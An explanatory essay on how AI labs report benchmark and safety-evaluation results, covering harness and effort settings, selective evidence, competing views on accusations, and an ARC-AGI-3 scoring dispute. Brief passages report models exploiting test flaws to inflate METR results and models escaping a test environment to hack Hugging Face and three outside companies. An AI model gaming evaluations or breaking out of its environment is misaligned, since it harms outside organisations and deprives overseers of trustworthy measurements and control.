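# How competing AI labs report capabilities, and what happens when they accuse each other of selective evidence

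## What AI labs report about their models, and how a true report can mislead

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI models and publish their own evidence of what the models can do. A capability report is any public statement of this evidence, from one row in a launch-day table to a chapter of a long safety document. Customers read these reports to choose a product, and governments and safety researchers read them to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Rivals, outside testers and journalists often complain that a lab chose its evidence to flatter its model or to frighten people. Readers need to know what goes into a score before they can judge such a complaint.

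### What a score belongs to

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each, and the score is the share the model gets right. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems. The model writes code for each one, and automatic tests check whether it works.

Scores on even simple benchmarks are noisy. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that one open model's average score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across several prompts and sampling settings. The differences were not statistically significant, because the test has only 198 questions. For a model that gets 77% right, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three percentage points, so a two-point lead from a single run is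 very weak evidence that one model is better.

Tests in which the model uses tools over many steps add a bigger complication, because the score also depends on the harness (many papers call it a scaffold). This is the software that sets the model's tools, memory, prompts and number of steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gains of two to four points that papers commonly treat as real advances.

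Other researchers find much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness did affect how many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) the models used, and one model used twice as many per solved task in one harness as in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) partly explains the disagreement. It measured how similar model rankings were under different harnesses, and the results ranged from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark, with a very wide margin of error, to 0.85 on another benchmark. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), the effects appeared only in particular pairings of model and harness, and their direction depended on the model. Readers therefore need to know which harness a lab used, because they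 can't correct its figure by subtracting a standard amount.

Results also depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers. For *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for the same drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at three effort levels, and paid 11.55 cents at "high", 17.70 at "xhigh" and 88.71 at "max". Using more tokens can also raise the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites cyberattack tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not plateaued.

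A model's name can also hide a difference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but a table in R&D World (2026) lists them at 84.3 and 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. When a safety filter is triggered in Fable, an older, weaker model takes over partway through the task.

Results also depend on the scoring rule. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave results for 477 of the 500 problems while Anthropic ran all 500, and that Anthropic averaged over five trials for one model, 25 for the next and five again for a later one. How strictly evaluators treat cheating can matter more than any of these choices. The independent evaluator METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13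 hours, but this fell to about six hours after reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

A complete report of a score includes the model version, harness, reasoning effort and scoring rule, but launch tables tend to give only the model's name and a number.

### Four kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
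| Launch page | The developer, on release day | Customers, press | Which model to buy |
| System card (or model card) | The developer, with a new model | Researchers, officials, careful customers | Whether the model has crossed a danger line, and which safeguards it needs |
| Risk report | The developer, every few months | Its board and staff, outside reviewers, the public | Whether to go on developing and deploying |
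| Outside evaluator's report | An organisation such as METR | The developer, officials, the public | Whether to believe the developer |

A launch page is an advertisement, though often an accurate one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices and output speeds alongside the news that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Eight days later, OpenAI headed its page for GPT-6.2 "A new standard for professional work".

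A system card is a long document that describes a release's test results, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with separate groups of tests for different levels of danger. A risk report covers more than a single release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

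An outside evaluator may test the model or review the developer's argument. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and judged that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### Why a test result is also safety evidence

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" for capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" for capability that could introduce unprecedented new ones. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.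 Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' progress in one year, so if the normal yearly gain were a factor of 9, the new gain would have to be a factor of 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about tests, safeguards, disclosure or restraint, and it often applies only once a model reaches a set threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first scaling policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version makes fewer unilateral promises and makes some commitments conditional on what competitors do. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It then planned to limit access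 to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. If a poorly built test harness had lowered Astra's scores, OpenAI might have seen no reason for those limits. The company that made the promise also runs the tests and reports the results, so the choices behind a score matter to people other than its customers.

### Selective evidence, and what it is not

Evidence is selective when someone chooses results, or separates them from other results, in a way that misleads, even if each result is true. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan critiqued several model launches in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when prompted to reason step by step, but compared this with rivals' scores obtained without such prompting. Without it, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's scores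 from a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released better versions. Both companies published accurate numbers, with some disclosure in a caption or footnote. Chan thought Anthropic's choice was not unreasonable and that the conclusion it suggested, that Opus was slightly better, was probably right.

Outright fabrication seems to be uncommon. Epoch AI compared labs' self-reported GPQA scores with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. Because the test had only 198 questions, the comparison would miss a score inflated by a percentage point or two, but it would catch a large fabricated gain.

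Errors are more common than fabrication and can make a reported number too high or too low. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected the effort level at which Fable had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". In August 2025, Willison reported that Microsoft's Azure cloud had been serving an open OpenAI model with software that ignored the effort setting, which lowered the model's score. Some errors affect a report's conclusions. Anthropic rated the risk from its models "very low" in its first risk report in February 2026 and later revised the rating to "low". As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains, Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate the model's answers in its first assessment.

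Rerunning a test has a fair chance of exposing a fabricated or mistaken result, but it can't reveal selective reporting, because the published number comes out the same. Detecting selective reporting requires the results the lab left out, which often only the lab has.

The usual forms are these, each with an invented example:

- **The benchmark.** A lab runs twelve coding benchmarks and prints the five on which its model came first.
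- **The settings.** A lab lets its model try each problem 32 times and submit its most frequent answer, and compares the result with single attempts.
- **The rival's settings.** A lab runs its own model at maximum effort and the competitor's at the default.
- **The version.** A lab prints the score of an internal model without safety filters, and sells the filtered one.
- **The run.** Eight runs land between 61% and 67%, and the table has 67%.
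- **The chart axis.** A bar chart starts at 80%, so that 84% stands twice as tall as 82%.
- **The redaction.** A lab reports nine biology tests that its model failed and removes the paragraph on the tenth as a trade secret.

Small reporting choices, such as publishing only the best of several runs, can make one model appear to lead. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points, the best of eight will be about 2.8 points above the mean on average, and papers present gains of that size as progress.

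Redaction, the removal of non-public information before publication, is the hardest to judge from outside because there are good reasons for it. In its policy, Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons to redact, and promises to disclose the existence of each redaction.

Unequal test settings are sometimes justified. OpenAI's playbook separates the claim that a model can do something from the claim that it beats another model. For a claim about what one model can do, the tester should use the strongest credible setup. For a comparison, the tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same harness or set of harnesses for every model. A lab can therefore fairly tune a harness to its own model and report the result as a ceiling, but the same figure becomes selective evidence when it appears beside rivals' untuned scores.

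### Three directions of bias

In the familiar case, a lab tries to win customers by overstating its model's abilities. Close competition makes this more tempting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March 2026 the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point gap means that the leader wins about 53% of its matches against the lowest-rated of the four. When models are this close, the choice of benchmark or effort level can determine which one ranks first.

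Thresholds give labs an incentive to understate what their models can do. A lab that finds a dangerous ability may have to add expensive safeguards or accept a delay, and it can miss the ability by not trying very hard to find it. OpenAI calls avoidable weakness in the test setup a "measurement failure" when the claim is about capability. Such failures happen even without any intent to hide an ability. Anthropic (2026) disclosed, in a review of its first year under its scaling policy, that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out ability, such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

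Statistical choices can also make a true report misleading. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, splitting the task into five steps and correcting for running five tests. This correction makes significance harder to reach, typically by requiring a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05. OpenAI reported no significant effect. Chan argued that the five steps made up one task and that, taken together, they did show a significant effect. The correction is a standard guard against false alarms, but it also makes a real danger easier to miss, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety test.

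A lab might also overstate danger. A frightening result can help advertise a model as powerful, make its maker look responsible, and strengthen the case for rules the company wants. Anthropic's policy openly ties risk findings to advocacy. If the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because competitors would anyway, its risk report must describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. A company that sincerely believed in the danger would do the same, so this requirement is not evidence of exaggeration.

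One result can trigger all three incentives. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network. The sales team can show the result to customers who want to find weaknesses in their own networks. The staff who apply the safety policy may have to restrict the model, which would reduce sales. The policy team can cite the result to legislators. These incentives need not cancel out, because they affect different statements. The same company could oversell coding on the launch page, test biology half-heartedly for the system card and exaggerate cyberattacks when addressing a parliament. Because labs have motives both to overstate and to understate results, nobody can tell from a lab's motives whether a particular number is too high or too low.

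## Four views of what the accusations do to trust

Some people think public accusations of selective evidence weaken trust in AI labs, and others think they keep the labs honest. Trust is worth protecting only when it is deserved, so an accusation does harm only when it makes people doubt accurate reports. It does good when it gets a misleading report corrected or warns readers about one.

Most opinions fall under four views, which can overlap. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, for example, attributes most of the confusion to inconsistent methods but also recommends that outsiders run the tests.

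### Erosion

On the erosion view, repeated charges teach the public and the labs themselves to discount everything a lab publishes. That includes its safety evidence, so promises that rest on the evidence weaken too. The argument has four premises:

1. People hear an accusation more easily than they can check it.
2. Their doubts spread from the disputed claim to the lab's other reports, and from one lab to the rest.
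3. They end up doubting more than the facts warrant.
4. Safety commitments work only if people believe the reports behind them.

To see how the discounting works, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and expects the lab to issue a warning 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. After a warning, the reader should put the chance of danger at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. Now suppose accusations of hype persuade the reader that the lab would issue a warning half the time even for a harmless model. The same warning then raises the estimate only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or about 31%. If the lab really does exaggerate that often, 31% is the right answer, and the accusations have made the reader's estimate more accurate. The erosion view therefore holds only if people discount warnings more than the lab's exaggeration justifies.

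Some accusers already target safety evidence directly. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, VandeHei (2026) interviewed Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the European AI company Domyn, who called OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings "a big lie". Sharka, who sells a competing product, thinks the labs want to prop up their valuations before going public. The labs insist that their fears are real and come from private tests and models that Sharka has never seen. That may well be true, but a reader who already doubts the labs has to take their word for the private tests too.

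Press coverage can also help spread doubt. Forlini's newsletter column *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) set OpenAI's changes to its launch scores beside an incident with its AI agents that the company had known about but not reported. Six days earlier, her *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) had warned that accusations of intellectual dishonesty could make it hard for customers and investors to tell which models are best. The erosion view depends on extending this worry to safety commitments, which she doesn't do.

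Labs' own safety commitments give them a reason to consult rivals' reports. Anthropic makes some of its promises conditional on what competitors do, and The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safety standards if a rival releases first. A lab with such a clause has to judge what its rivals have built and how well they have protected it, and the rivals' reports are an obvious source.

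But distrust may have causes other than the accusations. Lawrence Chan asked in the title of a 2024 essay whether you can trust an AI press release, and answered "Of course not". In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) interviewed two other researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who warned that labs often run models internally without safeguards. If people distrust labs mainly because of their conduct, the accusations only make that conduct more widely known.

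### Discipline

On the discipline view, accusation is a form of checking, and competitors are well placed to do it:

1. Rivals have the skill to notice what a report leaves out, because they run the same kinds of test.
2. They gain by pointing it out.
3. Readers can check the charge, so a lab that makes false ones pays for it.
4. The accused lab responds by publishing what was missing or correcting what was wrong.

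The clearest examples come from July 2025, when xAI released its model Grok 4 without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that there was "no system card" and no information about dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic also faulted the release. These charges were easy to check because anyone could look for the document. A rival would find it much harder to spot a test that a lab ran but left out of a long system card.

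Barak also wrote, in a post that Futurism quoted, that he hadn't wanted to comment on Grok's safety because he works at a competitor. Competition gives a company a motive to accuse its rivals, but it can also keep the company's best-informed employees quiet, because they expect readers to attribute their criticism to commercial interest.

Rivals also have little reason to publicise a fault they share. The same Fortune article cited an index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent but that all the major companies still lacked robust safety strategies. OpenAI's staff can safely criticise a rival for not publishing a system card, because OpenAI publishes its own, but they would find it harder to criticise weak risk assessment across the industry.

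*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a broader case for hostile checking. It argues that people in mainstream AI research have little incentive to break published results, so findings that pass a cursory review often become accepted. It says safety results should instead stay provisional until they have survived "hostile scrutiny", because a false sense of security could be catastrophic. It recommends planned replication, stress tests by several teams and third-party audits. This argument gives no particular support to quarrels between companies.

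Labs can also draw on their rivals' skills before any dispute arises. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's public models for alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said the approach "supports accountable and transparent evaluation". Such an exchange needs both companies' consent, and this one covered only public models, so it could not expose selective reporting about an unreleased model.

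### Measurement

People who hold the measurement view think that most disputes arise because scores depend on settings that nobody has standardised, and that bad faith is seldom the cause:

1. Ordinary changes in test settings move scores by as much as the gaps people argue about.
2. Labs choose different settings for ordinary reasons, such as deadlines and the design of their products.
3. Their choices do not consistently favour their own models.
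4. If labs published or standardised the settings, most disputes would end.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, makes this case most directly: "Benchmarks rarely measure AI models in isolation." When Forlini asked about the changed launch scores, an OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. An accused company has an obvious interest in this explanation, but outsiders also find it plausible. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that model versions, harnesses and grading are typically still changing in the final days before a launch. He wants companies that revise a score to report what changed in the test.

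*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, describes how an innocent inconsistency could arise. A lab plans to average ten trials, but technical faults spoil three. Everyone else is ready to launch, so the lab reports five trials instead of rerunning the test. A reader who later compares this figure with a ten-trial average sees an unexplained change of method.

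Launch tables often mix results from different sources. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in the same week of September 2026, and found that the companies took many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or from one another. Some scores for the same model differed widely between tables. On AutomationBench, Anthropic gave 26.9% for its own Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta gave 50.3% and 46.7%. Meta probably wasn't trying to make its rivals look weak, since its score for Opus 5 was nearly double Anthropic's, although a generous test setup might have raised the score of Meta's own model too. On OSWorld 2.0, Meta's score for Opus 5 was lower than Anthropic's, at 68.3% compared with 75.4%.

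Marie doesn't think copying scores is improper in itself, but the copied scores can end up beside a tuned score for the lab's own model. The table can then favour the lab that made it without anyone lying. The most vulnerable part of the measurement view is therefore its claim that labs' choices show no consistent bias.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that "it's better for their marketing". There is also at least one admission of worse conduct. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company had "fudged" results for its Llama 4 model, though Meta had earlier denied doing so. One such case doesn't refute a claim that bad faith is rare, but several would.

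Standard settings would also leave labs free to choose which benchmarks they publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that developers once relied on peer-reviewed papers to establish their models' abilities, but now do so mainly through press releases and blog posts that highlight selected benchmarks.

### Institutions

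On the institutions view, neither a lab's goodwill nor its rivals' hostility is enough, and only independent access to non-public evidence can support trust:

1. The evidence that would settle serious disputes is not public, and some of it should stay confidential.
2. Labs won't reliably volunteer evidence against themselves, and rivals cannot get at it.
3. An outside body can examine this evidence without leaking it.
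4. That body can be competent and independent enough for readers to accept its findings.

This view has the most explicit supporters. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that "transparency alone cannot enable well-calibrated trust" in the most capable systems and their makers. They argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret, and that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. Public information also rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The paper proposes audits in which independent experts see a company's private evidence. It has more than 40 authors, including staff of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, though they don't all endorse every claim.

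In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, credit both labs for telling the public, but conclude that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system". Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, similarly argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are the hardest to verify. The episode also somewhat supports the discipline view, because a competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review.

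Official and industry bodies support outside checks, some more strongly than others. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on measuring advanced AI, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says only that third-party assessments "may help" to build confidence in safety claims "in appropriate contexts". *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for certification because companies have developed methods for reducing risk, but customers still have no outward sign of which firms use them and which only claim to.

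A recent trial suggests that secure access is feasible, at least on a small scale. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the institute AVERI evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that kept both the model's weights and the test questions confidential. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the results of its run. Many disputes would require examining a company's internal records and decisions, which is a different task from running a confidential test.

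It is less clear that readers would or should accept the evaluators' findings. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Evaluators also depend on the companies they test, because safety testing relies on those companies' voluntary cooperation (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A shallow check could even do damage. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that restricted access makes evaluators miss more problems and erodes trust. Some advocates also have a stake in the outcome. Brundage, for example, works at AVERI, which carries out this kind of evaluation.

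### The questions that divide the views

Seven questions would help to decide between these views:

1. Are disputed scores false, or did the parties measure differently?
2. Do accusations lead to corrections? It matters whether the accusation caused the correction. OpenAI keeps a dated change log in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and an entry for September 22, 2026 records that it corrected health results after a misconfiguration, without naming anyone who prompted the change. The quality of the response matters as well. xAI did eventually publish a model card and a risk framework, but AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* judged that the framework would reduce risk very little.
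3. Can outsiders check a claim that a model is dangerous? The lab may not have released the model, and publishing the details might help attackers.
4. Do system cards give readers enough to check a claim? Reuel and Hardy complained that Astra's card did not even state the number of items in an internal test of false answers. Without that number, a reader can't work out the margin of error.
5. Can outside evaluators settle disputes? They need enough access to reach a finding, and both sides have to accept it.
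6. Do safety commitments depend on believing rivals' reports? *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research on hardware that would let companies prove they are keeping their commitments without exposing secrets. Such proof would matter most to labs that now have to take a rival's word.
7. Would audits change any of this? An audit might improve the evidence without changing what the public or a rival believes.

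The table lists the answer each view needs. "Either" means that the view could survive a yes or a no.

| Question | Erosion | Discipline | Measurement | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, or measured differently? | Either, if readers can't tell | Either, if rivals can tell | Measured differently | Either, if it takes private evidence to tell |
| Do accusations lead to corrections? | Seldom, or too late to restore belief | Often | Yes, mostly to clearer settings | Not reliably |
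| Can outsiders check claims of danger? | No | Yes, or at least rivals can | Yes, if they know the settings | Only with private access |
| Do system cards allow checking? | No | Yes | Yes, if they state the settings | No |
| Can outside evaluators settle disputes? | No, or too few people believe them | Either | Yes, with comparable settings | Yes, with enough access |
| Do commitments depend on belief in rivals? | Yes | Either | Either | Either, but a yes makes audits more valuable |
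| Would audits change this? | Either | Little, beyond what rivals achieve | Little, beyond standard settings | Yes |

Evidence against one view does not always support another. If accusations rarely lead to corrections, that counts against the discipline view, but it doesn't show that accusations erode trust, because most people may ignore them. Likewise, disputed scores could all turn out to be honest measurements after the public had already stopped believing them.

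## Are disputed scores false, or measured differently? The ARC-AGI-3 case

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had three scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games: 7.8%, 13.3% and 38.3%. The scores came from different sets of games and different harnesses, and none was false. The people involved published enough detail to explain most of the gaps.

### Games without instructions

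The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit whose donors include AI labs, built the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The foundation tested every game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

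Finishing a level earns little credit if the model wastes moves. The score for a level is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

where the human figure comes from a fairly strong player, such as the third best of the four or five who finished. The ratio can't exceed 1.15, and an unfinished level scores zero. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

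Suppose a model finishes three of five levels, using twice as many actions as the human on each. Its score for the game is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10%, although it completed more than half the levels. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored only 48%.

Squaring also magnifies the effect of the harness. If better memory lets an inefficient model finish the same levels with 41% fewer actions, its score nearly triples.

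The foundation divides its 135 games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games for its official leaderboard and sends them to the labs' models under agreements not to keep the data. It reserves the last 55 for a competition. According to the technical report, public-set scores never go on the official leaderboard because developers can tune their systems to games they have seen. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

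### Two scores, and OpenAI's reply

On the official board, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on July 9, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on July 24. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Sol's run at "max" effort, which cost $25,100, and Opus 5's at "high", which cost $20,700. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the foundation only had time to test Opus 5 on these games at high effort. More effort usually helps, so this difference, if it mattered, probably favoured Sol.

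OpenAI replied on July 29. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders had looked through Sol's attempts and concluded that two features of the official harness caused much of Sol's confusion.

One was the loss of the model's reasoning. On each turn, the official harness sent Sol the current grid and a record of earlier turns. Sol reasoned at length in private, then wrote a short reply ending in an action. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply, but discarded the private reasoning. On the next turn, Sol could see its previous action and a brief note, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again. With *retained reasoning*, the private reasoning stays in the conversation, as it does in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

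The other feature was that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 grids fit within that limit. The sixth level of one public game takes a person about 50 actions, so a model could lose its record of the start of a level before finishing it. With *compaction*, the model summarises the conversation when it gets too long and continues from the summary, so it can still have a shortened version of what it learned on level one when it reaches level six.

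OpenAI tested both settings together on the 25 public games. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3% with the official harness, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

This result casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which attributed low scores to weaknesses in the models' reasoning. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, would name the right idea and then drop it, comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong in turn. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well behave like that. But the harness can't explain everything, because Opus 4.7 scored even lower in the same analysis and typically settled on a wrong theory and stuck to it.

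OpenAI has a good case that deleting the reasoning was unfair, because human players remember why they made their last move, and ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and machines the same procedure. The foundation's defence is that it tells the model in the official prompt that the model's entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can write down anything it will need later. The official harness therefore also measures how well a model takes notes. That skill is useful, but OpenAI's models need it less in OpenAI's own products, which preserve the reasoning automatically.

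### Did Sol beat Opus 5?

In its post, OpenAI claimed only that two settings had tripled Sol's score, and it never mentioned Opus 5. The comparison with Anthropic's model appeared in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which set Sol's 38.3% against Opus 5's 30.2%. The two figures have almost nothing in common except the name of the benchmark:

| Model | Score | Games | Harness | Effort |
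|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 55 semi-private | Official | Max |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 55 semi-private | Official | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 25 public | Official | Max |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | 25 public | OpenAI's, with both settings | Max |

The choice of games alone could reverse the ranking. With the official harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus 5. This estimate is crude because the ratio may not be constant. The foundation has also given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. In its technical report, it calls the public games "materially easier", but in its current testing policy it calls them harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher, by no more than 15 points. If so, Sol might score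 38% to 53% on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings, which would beat Opus 5's official result.

OpenAI didn't rerun Anthropic's Opus 5 with equivalent settings, so its experiment doesn't show how much that model would have gained. According to The Decoder, the two sides disputed whether the foundation had tested Sol through an older API (the interface through which programs use a model) that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If Opus 5 kept its reasoning while Sol didn't, the official 22-point gap exaggerated Opus 5's lead. If both lost their reasoning, Opus 5 might also have improved a lot with equivalent settings.

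Some evidence suggests that Opus 5 had room to improve. NVIDIA ran it on the public games inside AVO, an agent system with persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. It scored 100%, finishing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. Comparing this score with Sol's, which is 62 points lower, would be as flawed as the comparison behind the "beats" headline, because AVO does much more than keep the model's reasoning and summarise old messages. NVIDIA also warns against treating the rise from 30% to 100% as a measure of AVO's contribution, since the effort setting and the rest of the test setup also changed.

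The claim that Sol beat Opus 5 might be true, but it has no sound support. The narrower claim that the settings nearly tripled Sol's score is much stronger, because it rests on the same model playing the same games.

### Which settings are fair?

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, responded that a harness is off limits if its makers built it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark's format into it. He accepts general-purpose API settings if the developer didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can have them. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. NVIDIA's system is harder to classify because its engineers wrote a special interface to connect a general-purpose agent to the games.

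The foundation had good reason to exclude custom harnesses. Its technical report describes a test in which researchers built harnesses after seeing three public games, and the foundation then tried them on the others. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the gain evidently came from a strategy that suited the first kind of game.

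Chollet acknowledged that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought it acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He also said that the foundation and OpenAI had already discussed at length how to test OpenAI's models, especially with compaction. The Decoder took him to be effectively conceding that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. That reading seems fair, although the foundation also defended its standard harness as the way to compare models on equal terms.

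### One model, twelve scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it both ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run, here rounded to the nearest $100:

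| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by about 36 points at max reasoning effort and by more than 80 at low effort. In the Standard harness, scores varied widely with effort but didn't rise steadily, and Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within 3.2 points of one another. The adapter also cost less at every setting, so Astra's higher scores didn't come from spending more.

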